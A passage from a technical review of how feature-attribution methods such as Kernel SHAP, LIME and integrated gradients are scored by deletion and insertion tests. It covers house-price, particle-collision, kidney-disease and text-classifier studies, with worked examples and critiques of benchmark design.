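Petsiuk and colleagues designed their area measure for classifiers, where the probability of the predicted class usually falls close to zero as pixels are removed. Predicted house prices don't fall that far. If the model predicts 9 million rupees for one house and 8 million for the reference house, most of the area under any curve between those prices comes from the first 8 million, which is the same for every feature ranking.

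Hama and colleagues therefore draw a straight line from f(x) to f(x′) and measure the area between the line and the curve. They call it the ABC, for "area between the curves". For removal it is

$$\mathrm{ABC}_{\text{del}}=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\Bigl(D(k)-\frac{k}{d}\,D(d)\Bigr)$$

Removing the loan applicant's features in attribution order changed the prediction by a running total of 0.25, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.40. The line rises by 0.10 per step, so the gaps are 0.15, 0.18, 0.12 and 0, and the ABC is 0.45. The shuffled order scores −0.57. A positive score means the early removals moved the prediction by more than an equal share each.

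Every ranking of the same input has the same line, so subtracting it can't change which method wins, even after averaging over many inputs. Subtracting the line does give zero a meaning, and it removes variation between houses that is unrelated to the rankings.

### Adding features back

Hama and colleagues also ran the insertion test, which starts from the reference point x′ and restores the original values of x, highest-ranked first. A good ranking should raise the output early, so the score is now the area above the line.

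If the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate terms with one for each feature, the two tests give the same area. Interactions pull them apart. Model A, with its two redundant features, shows how:

| Order | Deletion ABC | Insertion ABC |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP: x1, x2, x3 | −2 | 4 |
| Narrow LIME: x3, x1, x2 | −4 | 2 |
| Random, averaged | −4 | 4 |

Removing x1 has no effect while x2 is still there, but putting x1 back into an empty input immediately adds 6. SHAP beats narrow LIME by 2 in both tests. But SHAP beats random order only on deletion and ties with it on insertion, while narrow LIME ties with random order on deletion and does worse on insertion.

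### What a random order should score

For an additive model, the expected ABC of a random order is zero. Each feature is equally likely to appear in any position, so the first k of d features account on average for k/d of the total change, and the average curve is the straight line.

For other models, Hama and colleagues split the difference between f(x′) and f(x) into one term for each group of features. The term for a group u, written Δ_u, is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in u has its value from x. The expected insertion score of a random order is then

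$$E(\mathrm{ABC}_{\text{ins}})=\frac{d+1}{2}\sum_{|u|\ge 2}\frac{1-|u|}{1+|u|}\,\Delta_u$$

A positive joint effect lowers the score, because it appears only once all the features in the group are present. In Model A, x1 and x2 each add 6 alone but only 6 together, so their joint term is −6. The formula gives (4/2) × (−1/3) × (−6) = 4, as in the table.

For a random feature order, the expected deletion score is the expected insertion score with the opposite sign, because deleting in one order passes through the same inputs as inserting in the reverse order, and a shuffle is as likely as its reverse. Neither expected score has to be zero, so a study that uses the straight line as its random baseline can be wrong in either direction. It is safer to run the shuffles as well, as Hama and colleagues did.

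### When SHAP's order is the best possible

For an additive model, ranking by Shapley value gives the largest possible ABC. Replacing feature j changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, and that amount is its Shapley value. D(k) is the sum of these amounts over the removed features. Removing the k features with the largest Shapley values gives the largest possible sum, so the Shapley order maximizes D(k) at every k and therefore maximizes the area.

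The result also holds for an increasing function of an additive model. Logistic regression is the standard example, since it adds up one term per feature and then squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Removing the features with the largest terms still lowers the output most, because a lower total always means a lower probability. It remains to check that the Shapley values come in the same order as the terms. The difference between two features' Shapley values can be written as

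$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr)$$

If switching feature i from its reference value to its original value adds more to the total than switching feature j does, every bracket in the sum is positive, so feature i has the higher Shapley value.

This argument requires only positive weights, so it also applies to the LIME coefficients c_i(p) derived for Models A and B, at any kernel width. A version of LIME that switches features between x and the same x′, with enough samples and no penalty, would therefore also find the best order for a logistic regression and tie with SHAP at every k. The tabular versions of LIME are not guaranteed to do this. Even on Model C, which is additive, LIME with noise did worse than SHAP at k = 1.

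The result can fail when features interact, as it did for Model B, and Hama and colleagues construct a three-feature counterexample. They still think the score is useful for complicated models. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, a follow-up first posted in November 2022, Hama, Mase and Owen reason that simple models such as logistic regression often perform well, so more sophisticated models will often make similar predictions. That seems plausible for real inputs, but the test also runs the model on mixtures of two data points, where two models that agree on every real house can disagree.

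### House prices in Bangalore

The first experiment uses listings of houses in Bangalore, with 38 features. Floor area and number of bedrooms are continuous, and the other 36 are binary. Hama and colleagues kept only complete records, trained a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) on 80% of them, and ran the tests on 391 held-out houses. (They report 1,591 complete records, of which 391 would be about 25%, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.)

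The reference house for each test had to differ from the house under test in at least 12 features, so that there were enough features to rank. It also had to be among the 20 nearest houses that met this condition, which limits how strange the mixtures of the two houses can get. From those 20, they chose the house whose predicted price differed most from that of the house under test, because a pair with equal predicted prices leaves little to explain.

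Besides Kernel SHAP and LIME, they tested four methods that use the network's gradient, which is the slope of its output with respect to each feature:

- Vanilla gradient uses the slope at x as the score.
- Input×Gradient multiplies that slope by the feature's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight path from x′ to x, then multiplies each average by the distance the feature has moved.
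- DeepLIFT passes differences from x′ back through the network, and an earlier analysis described it as a one-step approximation to integrated gradients.

Binary features are awkward for integrated gradients because the path runs through values such as 0.4 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. Hama and colleagues considered more elaborate fixes but settled on feeding the fractional values to the network.

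The table gives the mean ABC for each method, with its standard error in brackets. Prices are in units of 10 million rupees.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.423 (0.032) | 0.628 (0.034) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.422 (0.032) | 0.572 (0.033) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.425 (0.031) | 0.548 (0.032) |
| LIME | 0.395 (0.032) | 0.499 (0.028) |
| Input×Gradient | 0.185 (0.029) | 0.206 (0.027) |
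| Vanilla gradient | −0.098 (0.029) | −0.093 (0.026) |
| Random order | −0.023 (0.012) | −0.020 (0.023) |

On deletion, LIME reaches 93% of Kernel SHAP's area, and the gap of 0.028 is smaller than the standard error of either mean. On insertion, it reaches 79%, and the gap of 0.129 is about three times the standard error of a difference between two independent means. The means aren't independent, though, since both methods explain the same houses. For Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, the table also gives the standard error of the house-by-house difference, which on insertion is 0.007, compared with more than 0.03 for each mean. The same calculation for LIME might well have settled whether the deletion gap is more than noise too, but the table doesn't include it.

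Kernel SHAP clearly outperforms LIME on insertion but has at most a small lead on deletion, so the deletion test alone would have suggested a near tie.

Kernel SHAP also used 120,000 samples, whereas the default limit that Amparore and colleagues report for the official software would be 2,124 for 38 features. In the follow-up, the number of samples mattered for a related Shapley method on a chemistry problem with 1,024 features. Its mean insertion ABC was 0.052 with 2,049 samples and 0.149 with 500,000. A fast approximation that needs no random sampling reached 0.330. Hama and colleagues explain that the sampled scores are right on average, but their noise scrambles the ranking, which lowers the area. The house-price result therefore applies to a well-sampled Kernel SHAP, and someone using the default settings might see a smaller lead or none.

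### Electron collisions at CERN

The second dataset describes collisions recorded at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each record has 16 features giving the energy, momenta, angles and charge of two electrons (or positrons). The network predicts their invariant mass, which physicists compute from the energies and momenta and which ranges from 2 to 110 GeV in the data. Hama and colleagues trained the network on 79,931 collisions and used 2,000 others for testing. The 16 features have 65,536 subsets, few enough to compute Kernel SHAP exactly, so sampling noise does not affect its ranking.

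They chose reference collisions much as they had chosen reference houses, except that all 16 features had to differ.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 16.752 (0.176) | 18.535 (0.215) |
| DeepLIFT | 16.646 (0.176) | 18.118 (0.211) |
| Integrated gradients | 16.315 (0.173) | 18.289 (0.213) |
| LIME | 15.845 (0.170) | 17.319 (0.209) |
| Input×Gradient | 7.940 (0.187) | 7.620 (0.216) |
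| Vanilla gradient | 0.226 (0.256) | −1.310 (0.252) |
| Random order | −0.268 (0.179) | −0.380 (0.175) |

LIME's area is 95% of Kernel SHAP's on deletion and 93% on insertion. With 2,000 collisions, both gaps are about four standard errors even if we treat the means as independent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are much smaller than the gap between either method and a random order.

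In the paper's overall assessment, Kernel SHAP performed best, and integrated gradients came close with much less computation. On the house prices, integrated gradients needed 500 points along its path, while Kernel SHAP used 120,000 samples. However, integrated gradients requires a model with usable gradients, while Kernel SHAP and LIME do not.

### The same network with other reference points

Hama and colleagues repeated the CERN test with two other choices of x′. One was a collision picked at random, and the other was an artificial point with the average value of every feature. The network and the 2,000 collisions stayed the same. These are the insertion scores:

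| Reference point x′ | Kernel SHAP | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby collision with a very different prediction | 18.5 | 17.3 | −0.4 |
| Random collision | 30.4 | 27.0 | 3.8 |
| Average of every feature | 23.5 | 11.9 | 4.2 |

Kernel SHAP does better than LIME with all three reference points, but the gap varies greatly. If we subtract the random-order score from both, LIME achieves 94% of Kernel SHAP's improvement with the first reference point, 87% with the second and 40% with the third. The third is the average, a common default, and anyone who had used only that would have concluded that LIME was far worse. Hama and colleagues call the average unphysical because its particles have a charge near zero, while real particles have a charge of +1 or −1.

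Input×Gradient moved in the opposite direction, from 7.6 with the nearby collision to 21.6 with the average. This is probably because the features were standardised, which makes every average 0. A feature's value is then its distance from the average, so Input×Gradient happens to use the right reference point.

The random-order scores of about 4 are many standard errors from zero, so by the formula above the network can't be additive between these pairs of points. The theorem on optimal ordering therefore doesn't guarantee Kernel SHAP's win here.

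Deletion scores are also much lower than insertion scores with the two other reference points. Kernel SHAP scores 11.8 on deletion with random collisions and 7.6 with the average. Hama and colleagues attribute this to the predictions, which never fall below zero but are sometimes very high. A deletion curve therefore cannot fall far below the line, while an insertion curve can rise far above it. As a result, the areas from the two tests are not on the same scale.

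One randomly paired collision had an insertion ABC above 150 because the network's output rose sharply for artificial inputs between x′ and x. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both found the features responsible. Their attributions describe the network correctly, but on inputs that may be physically impossible. Only eight of the 16 features are independent, and physicists compute the rest from them, so replacing some features and not others can produce an electron whose energy contradicts its momentum.

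### Where along the curve the methods separate

The areas don't show at which k LIME falls behind. Hama and colleagues plot removal curves only for single houses or collisions, and most of their close comparisons are between Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For those two methods, the pairs with the largest gap in one test often have hardly any gap in the other.

Different kinds of ranking error can produce the same small gap in area. Suppose LIME and SHAP rank the features identically, except that LIME swaps the fifth and sixth. The top k features are then the same at every k except 5, so the curves differ only there. In an additive model, the loss in area is the difference between the two features' effects. LIME could therefore lose 5% of the area through one bad mistake near the top or through many swaps between features of similar importance. The difference would matter a great deal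 to a user who reads only the first three features.

### A different score on the same data

The follow-up reuses the CERN figures for Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients without rerunning them, and leaves out LIME. It scores a ranking by averaging the network's predictions for real collisions that resemble the target on its top k features, so it never has to create an artificial input by replacing features. Two values count as similar if they differ by no more than 10% of the feature's range.

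Hama and colleagues tested cohort Shapley, which computes Shapley values from the same kind of average. On insertion, cohort Shapley got 10.2 under the new score and integrated gradients got 2.3. Under the original score, with nearby reference collisions, integrated gradients got 18.3 and cohort Shapley got 5.8. They had expected a reversal like this, because each method does better on the score that matches its definition of importance. They didn't run Kernel SHAP under the new score because it would have taken too much computation, but they expected it to do only slightly better than integrated gradients.

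They strongly prefer the version with real data, since the other can require predictions for wildly unrealistic inputs. Kernel SHAP still beat LIME in the replacement test, but part of its advantage may come from the test replacing features in the same way as Kernel SHAP does.

Other researchers have since used a version of the straight-line score in *XpertAI* (2024), which proposes a way of explaining regression models. Their version divides by the distance between the input and the reference point. The paper notes that evaluation methods for regression have received little attention. It treats the straight line as equivalent to random sorting, an equivalence that is exact only for additive models. Its published comparison applies the score to integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, so it does not test the ranking of Kernel SHAP above LIME.

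## Kidney disease records: a benchmark by the authors of SHAP

For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids the heavy sampling that Kernel SHAP needed on the house prices. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented TreeExplainer, software for TreeSHAP, and a benchmark that compares it with other attribution methods, including LIME. The paper's first and last authors, Lundberg and Su-In Lee, also wrote the original SHAP paper.

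The benchmark's main dataset follows 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease over 10,745 clinic visits, with 333 features per visit. The model predicts whether a patient will reach end-stage renal disease within four years. At that stage, the kidneys work at 10–15% of normal capacity. The benchmark covers three kinds of classifier: a single decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees) and gradient boosted trees (which add up many small trees, each correcting earlier trees' errors).

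The preprint scores eight explanation methods on 21 metrics. The 2020 journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, scores ten methods on 15 metrics.

### Keeping and removing

Eighteen of the 21 metrics hide some features and measure the effect on the model. These are six tests, each run with three ways of filling in the hidden values.

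| Test | Features kept or removed | Measured | A good method makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | keeps those with the highest scores | output | high |
| Keep negative | keeps those with the lowest scores | output | low |
| Keep absolute | keeps those with the largest scores of either sign | accuracy | high |
| Remove positive | removes those with the highest scores | output | low |
| Remove negative | removes those with the lowest scores | output | high |
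| Remove absolute | removes those with the largest scores of either sign | accuracy | low |

A keep test starts with every feature hidden and restores the top-ranked ones, much like the insertion test. But the signed versions have an extra rule. In "keep positive", features with negative scores stay hidden throughout, and "remove positive" mirrors this by never removing them. For the refused loan applicant, whose income has a score of −0.10, the two curves are:

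| Share of features | Kept | Output | Removed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | nothing | 0.30 | nothing | 0.70 |
| 25% | existing debt | 0.55 | existing debt | 0.45 |
| 50% | + missed payments | 0.74 | + missed payments | 0.32 |
| 75% | + years in job | 0.78 | + years in job | 0.28 |
| 100% | no further change | 0.78 | no further change | 0.28 |

Neither curve ends where a full removal test would. If another method gave income a small positive score by mistake, its keep curve would end at 0.70 and its removal curve at 0.30. Two methods can therefore still differ at the right-hand end of these curves, whereas their curves always meet once every feature has been removed. These tests can thus detect a wrong sign that a full removal test can miss.

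### Why signed and absolute tests can disagree

Suppose a simple kidney disease model adds up three contributions on the log-odds scale and predicts progression when the total is above 0. The numbers and the two attribution methods, P and Q, are invented.

| Feature | True contribution | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood creatinine | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| High blood pressure | +2 | +2 | +3 |
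| Low urine protein | −6 | −1 | −6 |

The total is −1, so the model predicts that this patient's disease will not progress. Suppose that prediction is correct. In the "remove positive" test at k = 1, P scores better than Q, because removing P's top positive feature, creatinine, lowers the output to −4, while removing Q's, blood pressure, lowers it only to −3.

In the absolute test, P again removes creatinine, and the prediction stays correct. Q removes urine protein, which changes the output to +5 and makes the prediction wrong. Q scores better because this test gives higher scores for a larger loss of accuracy. P is better at ordering the features that raise the output, while Q is better at finding the feature with the largest effect. Exact SHAP would return the true contributions here and match the better method in each test.

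The absolute tests measure accuracy, so their results depend on the true labels as well as on the model. Suppose a second patient has contributions of +3, +2 and −4, and the disease does progress. The model's output of +1 is correct. Removing the −4 feature, which has the largest effect on the output, raises it to +5, further on the correct side. The test therefore counts against a ranking that correctly puts this feature first.

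For the kidney data, Lundberg and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model scores a patient whose disease progressed higher than one whose disease did not. Averaging over patients makes cases like the second one less damaging, but these tests still don't measure D(k). Later benchmark code in the SHAP package, shown in *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, keeps the same division, using the model's output for the signed tests and its squared error against the true values for the absolute ones.

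### Three ways to fill in a hidden value

"Mask" replaces each hidden feature with its mean. "Resample" replaces the hidden values with those from a random training row, repeats this 100 times and averages the model's outputs. If the features are independent, this average estimates the model's expected output given the visible features. Masking does so only if the model is also linear, which tree models are not.

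"Impute" predicts the hidden values from the visible ones, using the correlations in the data. This is meant to avoid impossible patients, such as one with anaemia but a normal hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood).

Lundberg and colleagues warn that imputation encourages methods to credit correlated features. Suppose a model uses creatinine but does not use a second blood measurement that closely tracks it. If a keep test gives the model only the second measurement, imputation fills in roughly the right creatinine value, and the output changes as if the second measurement mattered. An explanation that wrongly credits the unused feature can therefore score well. The journal version drops the six imputation metrics, reducing the total from 21 to 15.

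Both versions also leave out tests that retrain the model after hiding features. Lundberg and colleagues explain that a retrained model can switch its dependence from one correlated feature to another, which can make the result misleading.

### From a curve to one score

For each test, Lundberg and colleagues hide or keep eleven fractions of the features. They average the curve over 100 test samples and ten models, each trained on a different split of the data, and then take the area under it. If we join the loan applicant's points with straight lines, the area is 0.65 for "keep positive", where higher is better, and 0.39 for "remove positive", where lower is better.

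With 333 features, eleven points are on average about 33 features apart. In Models A and B, the leading method changed between k = 1 and k = 2. A similar change on the kidney data could easily fall between two points and not affect the score. The benchmark is better at showing which method does well over the whole range than which one picks the best first few features.

### What column scaling does to a gap

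The main results appear as a grid of coloured tiles, with a row for each method and a column for each metric in the journal version. Lundberg and colleagues rescale every column so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\text{scaled score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{worst}}{\text{best}-\text{worst}}$$

This puts seconds of runtime and areas under curves on a common scale, but it hides how far apart the methods are. Areas of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do areas of 0.802, 0.800 and 0.798.

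The scaled score also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. To show how much, the table gives the deletion results from the CERN collisions scaled with all seven rankings, and again without the three weakest (Input×Gradient, vanilla gradient and random order).

| Method | Deletion ABC | Scaled among seven | Scaled among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 16.752 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
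| DeepLIFT | 16.646 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.315 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 15.845 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

LIME's result is the same in both columns, but its scaled score is nearly perfect in one and the lowest possible in the other. Including a very weak method brings the other methods' scaled scores close together, and leaving it out spreads them apart. The journal version sorts methods by their average scaled score, so adding or dropping one method could change the order of two others.

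### Three metrics that do not test the ranking

The remaining three metrics measure runtime, local accuracy and consistency. They count towards the average, but none of them concerns which features a method ranks highest.

Runtime is the time a method takes to explain 1,000 predictions. Lundberg and colleagues found that TreeExplainer was several orders of magnitude faster than model-agnostic methods such as Kernel SHAP on moderately sized models. This speed is useful to anyone explaining predictions for thousands of patients, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanations are sound.

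Local accuracy is SHAP's guarantee that the scores sum to the prediction. A method's mark depends on its error ratio, which is the typical size of the error in that sum divided by the typical size of the output. A ratio below one in a million gives a mark of 1.00, one between 0.05 and 0.10 gives 0.60, and one between 0.50 and 0.70 gives 0.10. Exact SHAP values always get 1.00.

LIME's result can depend on its kernel. With a narrow kernel, LIME's scores for Model A sum to 2, while the model's output is 8. This is an error ratio of 0.75, which gives a result below 0.10. With a very wide kernel, the scores sum to 8 and the result is 1.00.

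Lundberg and colleagues scored each method's consistency by whether theory guarantees it exactly, only with infinite sampling, or not at all. They did not measure it directly, because that would mean searching a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features. Exact Shapley values have the full guarantee, so TreeExplainer again gets the top score by construction.

In the journal version, these three metrics make up a fifth of the total. If TreeExplainer were best on all three and LIME worst, these metrics, which don't involve hiding features, would alone give TreeExplainer a lead of 0.20 over LIME in the average scaled score. In the preprint, which has 21 metrics, the lead would be 0.14.

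The other 12 metrics also overlap. For a linear model, masking and resampling produce the same curve on average, and keep and remove tests give equivalent areas if every feature is eventually hidden or restored. The results can differ for tree models, which are not linear, but 12 wins on these tests are still weaker evidence than 12 wins on unrelated tests.

### Where SHAP and LIME came

Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeExplainer outperformed the alternatives on the kidney data across all three classifiers. It also ranked first on two synthetic datasets with 60 features each, one with independent features and one with tightly correlated groups. The synthetic tests used regression models instead of classifiers, and the preprint lists only 13 metrics for them.

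The published results support the claim that TreeExplainer did best overall, but they don't give a number for its lead over LIME on any of the three classifiers or at any k. The tiles rank the methods for each classifier but don't show raw scores, and neither version of the paper discusses LIME's rank. The preprint's supplement plots all 18 keep and removal curves for the random forest but doesn't list the areas under them.

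The paper does explain the results of two other methods. One is the Saabas method, which follows a prediction down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its split. It works like SHAP but uses only one order of adding features. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" for half of all patients, independently, and a tree outputs 1 when both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.25. For a patient with both, the first split raises the expected output to 0.50 and the second raises it to 1, so Saabas gives the first feature 0.25 and the second 0.50. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each 0.375.

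The trees in a forest split in different orders, which partly evens out the bias. Lundberg and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no features, Saabas values converge to SHAP values as the number of fully grown random trees goes to infinity. Consistent with this, they found that as the number of trees increases, Saabas approximates SHAP better and performs better as an attribution method.

The other is MAPLE, which fits a local linear model, as LIME does. Lundberg and colleagues note that MAPLE tends to do poorly on these tests because it models the function's local gradient rather than the effect of hiding a feature. This is the difference between slope and contribution in Model C, and the same problem would affect any version of LIME that ranks features by slope.

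TreeExplainer's result also may not carry over to Kernel SHAP, whose ranking depends on the number of samples. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that model-agnostic Shapley methods would need almost two days of processor time to explain the whole kidney dataset while keeping the standard deviation of the sampling noise below 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect.

### How far to trust a benchmark by SHAP's authors

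According to the journal version's statement of contributions, Lundberg designed the algorithms and the metrics and ran experiments. The team had a method to promote, and it chose which metrics to include, how to combine them and how to run LIME. Those choices shape the result, though the team's interest doesn't make it wrong. The "resample" test also hides features in much the same way as one version of TreeExplainer.

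However, they published Python code for every metric and drew on earlier evaluations by other researchers. Anyone can repeat the synthetic tests, change LIME's kernel width or drop the three metrics that don't test the ranking. Repeating the kidney test is harder because the patient data are available only from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases.

I think the benchmark, from 2019 and 2020, is good evidence that exact SHAP values rank features well for tree models over a wide range of k, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap between SHAP and LIME.

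## Text classifiers: removing words

Every visit in the kidney data has the same 333 features, but texts differ in length. Removing ten words deletes half of a typical tweet but only a small part of a long film review. Researchers therefore usually set k as a percentage of the words in each text.

### What it means to remove 10% of a text

The same percentage can cover very different numbers of words. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen et al., 2020) uses datasets in which a tweet averages about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a film review about 835. Removing 10% takes 2 tokens from the tweet and 83 from the review. Few people would read an explanation that lists that many, so for reviews even the first step of the test removes more of the ranking than most people would use. In a 19-word sentence, 5% is slightly less than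 one word, so rounding decides whether the test removes anything.

Splitting words into tokens can also change the ranking. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) scored the tokens in prompts to eight small language models. The word "Sentence" scored lower in GPT-Neo, which splits it into two tokens, than in models that keep it whole. An important word could drop out of the top 10% just because two tokens share its score.

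Researchers commonly remove a word either by deleting it, which shortens the text, or by replacing it with a mask token, which keeps the remaining words in position. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves fluent text with the opposite meaning, while masking it marks where a word is missing. Either method can produce text unlike any in the model's training data. Some researchers instead have a language model fill the gaps.

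The choice between signed and absolute scores matters for words too. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) tests explanations of classifiers that detect dementia from people's descriptions of a picture, at k = 5%, 20% and 50%. Removing tokens in order of absolute score sometimes raised the predicted probability of dementia in each of the three models. The tokens with the largest absolute scores mostly counted against the diagnosis.

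### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Studies of text models often use two measures from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average both measures over every k. For a text x of L words,

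$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x)-f(x\text{ without its top }k)\bigr)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x)-f(\text{only the top }k\text{ of }x)\bigr)$$

The first formula is the area score with k = 0 included, or AOPC for a single input.

The same word can score poorly on one measure and well on the other. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one of the three adjectives changes little. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence a 0.95 probability of being positive, 0.94 without "great", and 0.93 when "great" is the only word left. A ranking that puts "great" first then has a comprehensiveness of only 0.01 at k = 1, which looks like a failure, but a sufficiency of 0.02, which is close to perfect.

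Sufficiency is a form of the insertion test, so a ranking's sufficiency equals the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking. Random rankings should therefore score about the same on both measures, and in Zhou and Shah's experiment they score 0.218 and 0.212.

### LIME and Shapley sampling on three kinds of network

Atanasova and colleagues compared LIME with Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a fixed number of random orders. It has the same target as SHAP but doesn't use Kernel SHAP's regression. They used three tasks:

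- e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither (9,824 test pairs);
- film reviews, where it judges sentiment (199 test reviews);
- tweets, also for sentiment (2,748 test tweets).

For each task they trained three kinds of network, five times each from different random starting points. The networks were BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters; a CNN, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words; and an LSTM, which reads the text in sequence.

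They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, highest-scored first, measured the network's performance at each step and took the area under the curve. Performance depends on the correct labels, so the test doesn't measure D(k) directly. The table appears to show the performance that remains, in percent, with the standard deviation over the five networks in brackets. Their formula instead averages the drop in performance, for which a higher score would be better, but they label lower scores as better in the results, and the numbers fit that label. The LSTM's F1 score on film reviews (a measure of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1) starts at only 0.57, so an average drop of 0.44 would leave it far below the 0.36 of an untrained LSTM.

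| Network | Ranking | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME | 48.14 (10.8) | 59.04 (13.7) | 42.17 (7.9) |
| BERT | Shapley sampling | 56.05 (0.7) | 65.84 (11.8) | 52.99 (4.2) |
| CNN | LIME | 56.16 (1.7) | 59.09 (8.5) | 65.78 (1.6) |
| CNN | Shapley sampling | 51.78 (2.2) | 59.69 (8.4) | 64.72 (1.8) |
| LSTM | LIME | 51.93 (7.7) | 44.41 (3.0) | 54.95 (3.2) |
| LSTM | Shapley sampling | 51.05 (4.5) | 44.05 (3.1) | 53.97 (6.0) |
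| One row for all three | Random order | 56.05 (0.7) | 49.26 (1.9) | 56.45 (2.4) |

Which method leads depends on the network. With BERT, LIME leads on all three tasks by 7 to 11 points. With the LSTM, Shapley sampling leads on all three, but by at most 1 point. With the CNN, Shapley sampling leads by 4.4 points on e-SNLI and 1.1 on tweets, while LIME leads by 0.6 on film reviews.

Most of these gaps could be noise. If we treat the five networks per method as independent, only LIME's lead with BERT on tweets and Shapley sampling's lead with the CNN on e-SNLI exceed two standard errors. In both cases the leading method also used more arithmetic operations than the other, about twice as many for LIME on BERT and about 2,000 times as many for Shapley sampling on the CNN. LIME's lead with BERT on e-SNLI is also doubtful because the Shapley score and its standard deviation match the random baseline's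 to the last digit, which may be a copying error.

The comparison with random order is also unreliable, because each task has only one random score for three networks that start from different levels of performance. On film reviews, BERT starts at 0.86 and the LSTM at 0.57, so the LSTM's scores would be lower for any ranking. Both methods did 8 to 9 points worse than random for the CNN on tweets, which would be a serious failure if the comparison were reliable.

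Neither method did well by the standards of this study. Input×Gradient beat LIME and Shapley sampling in all nine combinations here, although it came far behind LIME and Kernel SHAP on house prices. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, so a gradient method has to merge many values into one score per word. Atanasova and colleagues tried the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the values, and the average. For BERT on e-SNLI, Input×Gradient scored 37 with the norm and 57 with the average, and 57 is slightly worse than random. That 20-point gap is larger than any gap between LIME and Shapley sampling. They suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between words.

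The areas don't show whether the curves for LIME and Shapley sampling cross. They also don't cover k = 1, since the first step already removes about two words from a tweet. Atanasova and colleagues also average the removal test with four other properties, such as agreement with human annotators. LIME beats Shapley sampling in six of the nine combinations on that average but in four on the removal test alone, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to the removal result.

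### Six techniques on five encoder models

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared LIME, SHAP and four other techniques on five models that read text and classify it, from TinyBERT to the much larger DeBERTa-xlarge. They conclude that LIME consistently outperforms the rest across several metrics. They used four metrics, and none of them is a removal test:

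- Human-reasoning agreement compares the explanation's word ranking with rankings by three machine-learning experts, on 100 texts per dataset.
- Robustness measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
- Consistency checks whether two copies of a model that pay attention to similar words also get similar explanations.
- Contrastivity measures how different the explanations for two classes are.

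Robustness comes closest to a removal test, because it can involve masking or deleting high-scoring words. But it measures how much the words' scores change, while a removal test measures how much the model's output changes. A method that gave every word the same score in every text would be perfectly robust but would do no better in a removal test than a random ordering of the words.

LIME's clearest wins are on human agreement, which is evidence of plausibility. For DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews, it scored 0.97 and SHAP scored 0.66. A technique that displays the model's attention weights came first on robustness and consistency. Its consistency score of 0.9999 is unsurprising, since that metric compares explanations with attention weights. Mersha and colleagues' ranking therefore gives no evidence about which method would win a removal test.

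### Larger language models

A classifier outputs a probability that can fall when words go, but a model that writes text outputs a whole response. Shilpika and colleagues use the probability of the original response, which they get by multiplying the model's probabilities for each of its tokens in turn. Their score for a prompt token is

$$A=\log\frac{\Pr(\text{response}\mid\text{full prompt})}{\Pr(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt with that token unknown})}$$

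The score is a leave-one-out effect on a log scale. If hiding a token makes the response four times less likely, the token scores log 4, or about 1.4. A negative score means hiding the token makes the response more likely. The models in this study have at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

*Noiser* (2025) measures k instead of fixing it in advance. The test starts with all the tokens and removes the lowest-ranked one by one until a second model, acting as a judge, no longer produces the original output. The score is the share of tokens left at that point, so lower is better. The test is related to sufficiency. Occlusion, which scores each token by the effect of removing it alone, needed the smallest share. LIME and the paper's own method came next, with nearly equal scores. Comparing LIME's score with a SHAP score from another study wouldn't be meaningful,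 because the models and tests differ. Zhou and Shah did run both LIME and SHAP on the same model, although their main interest was in a third ranking.

### Searching for the order that scores best

Zhou and Shah noticed that anyone can compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the model, the input and a ranking, without knowing how the model works. One can therefore search directly for the ranking with the best score, instead of designing an explanation method and hoping it scores well.

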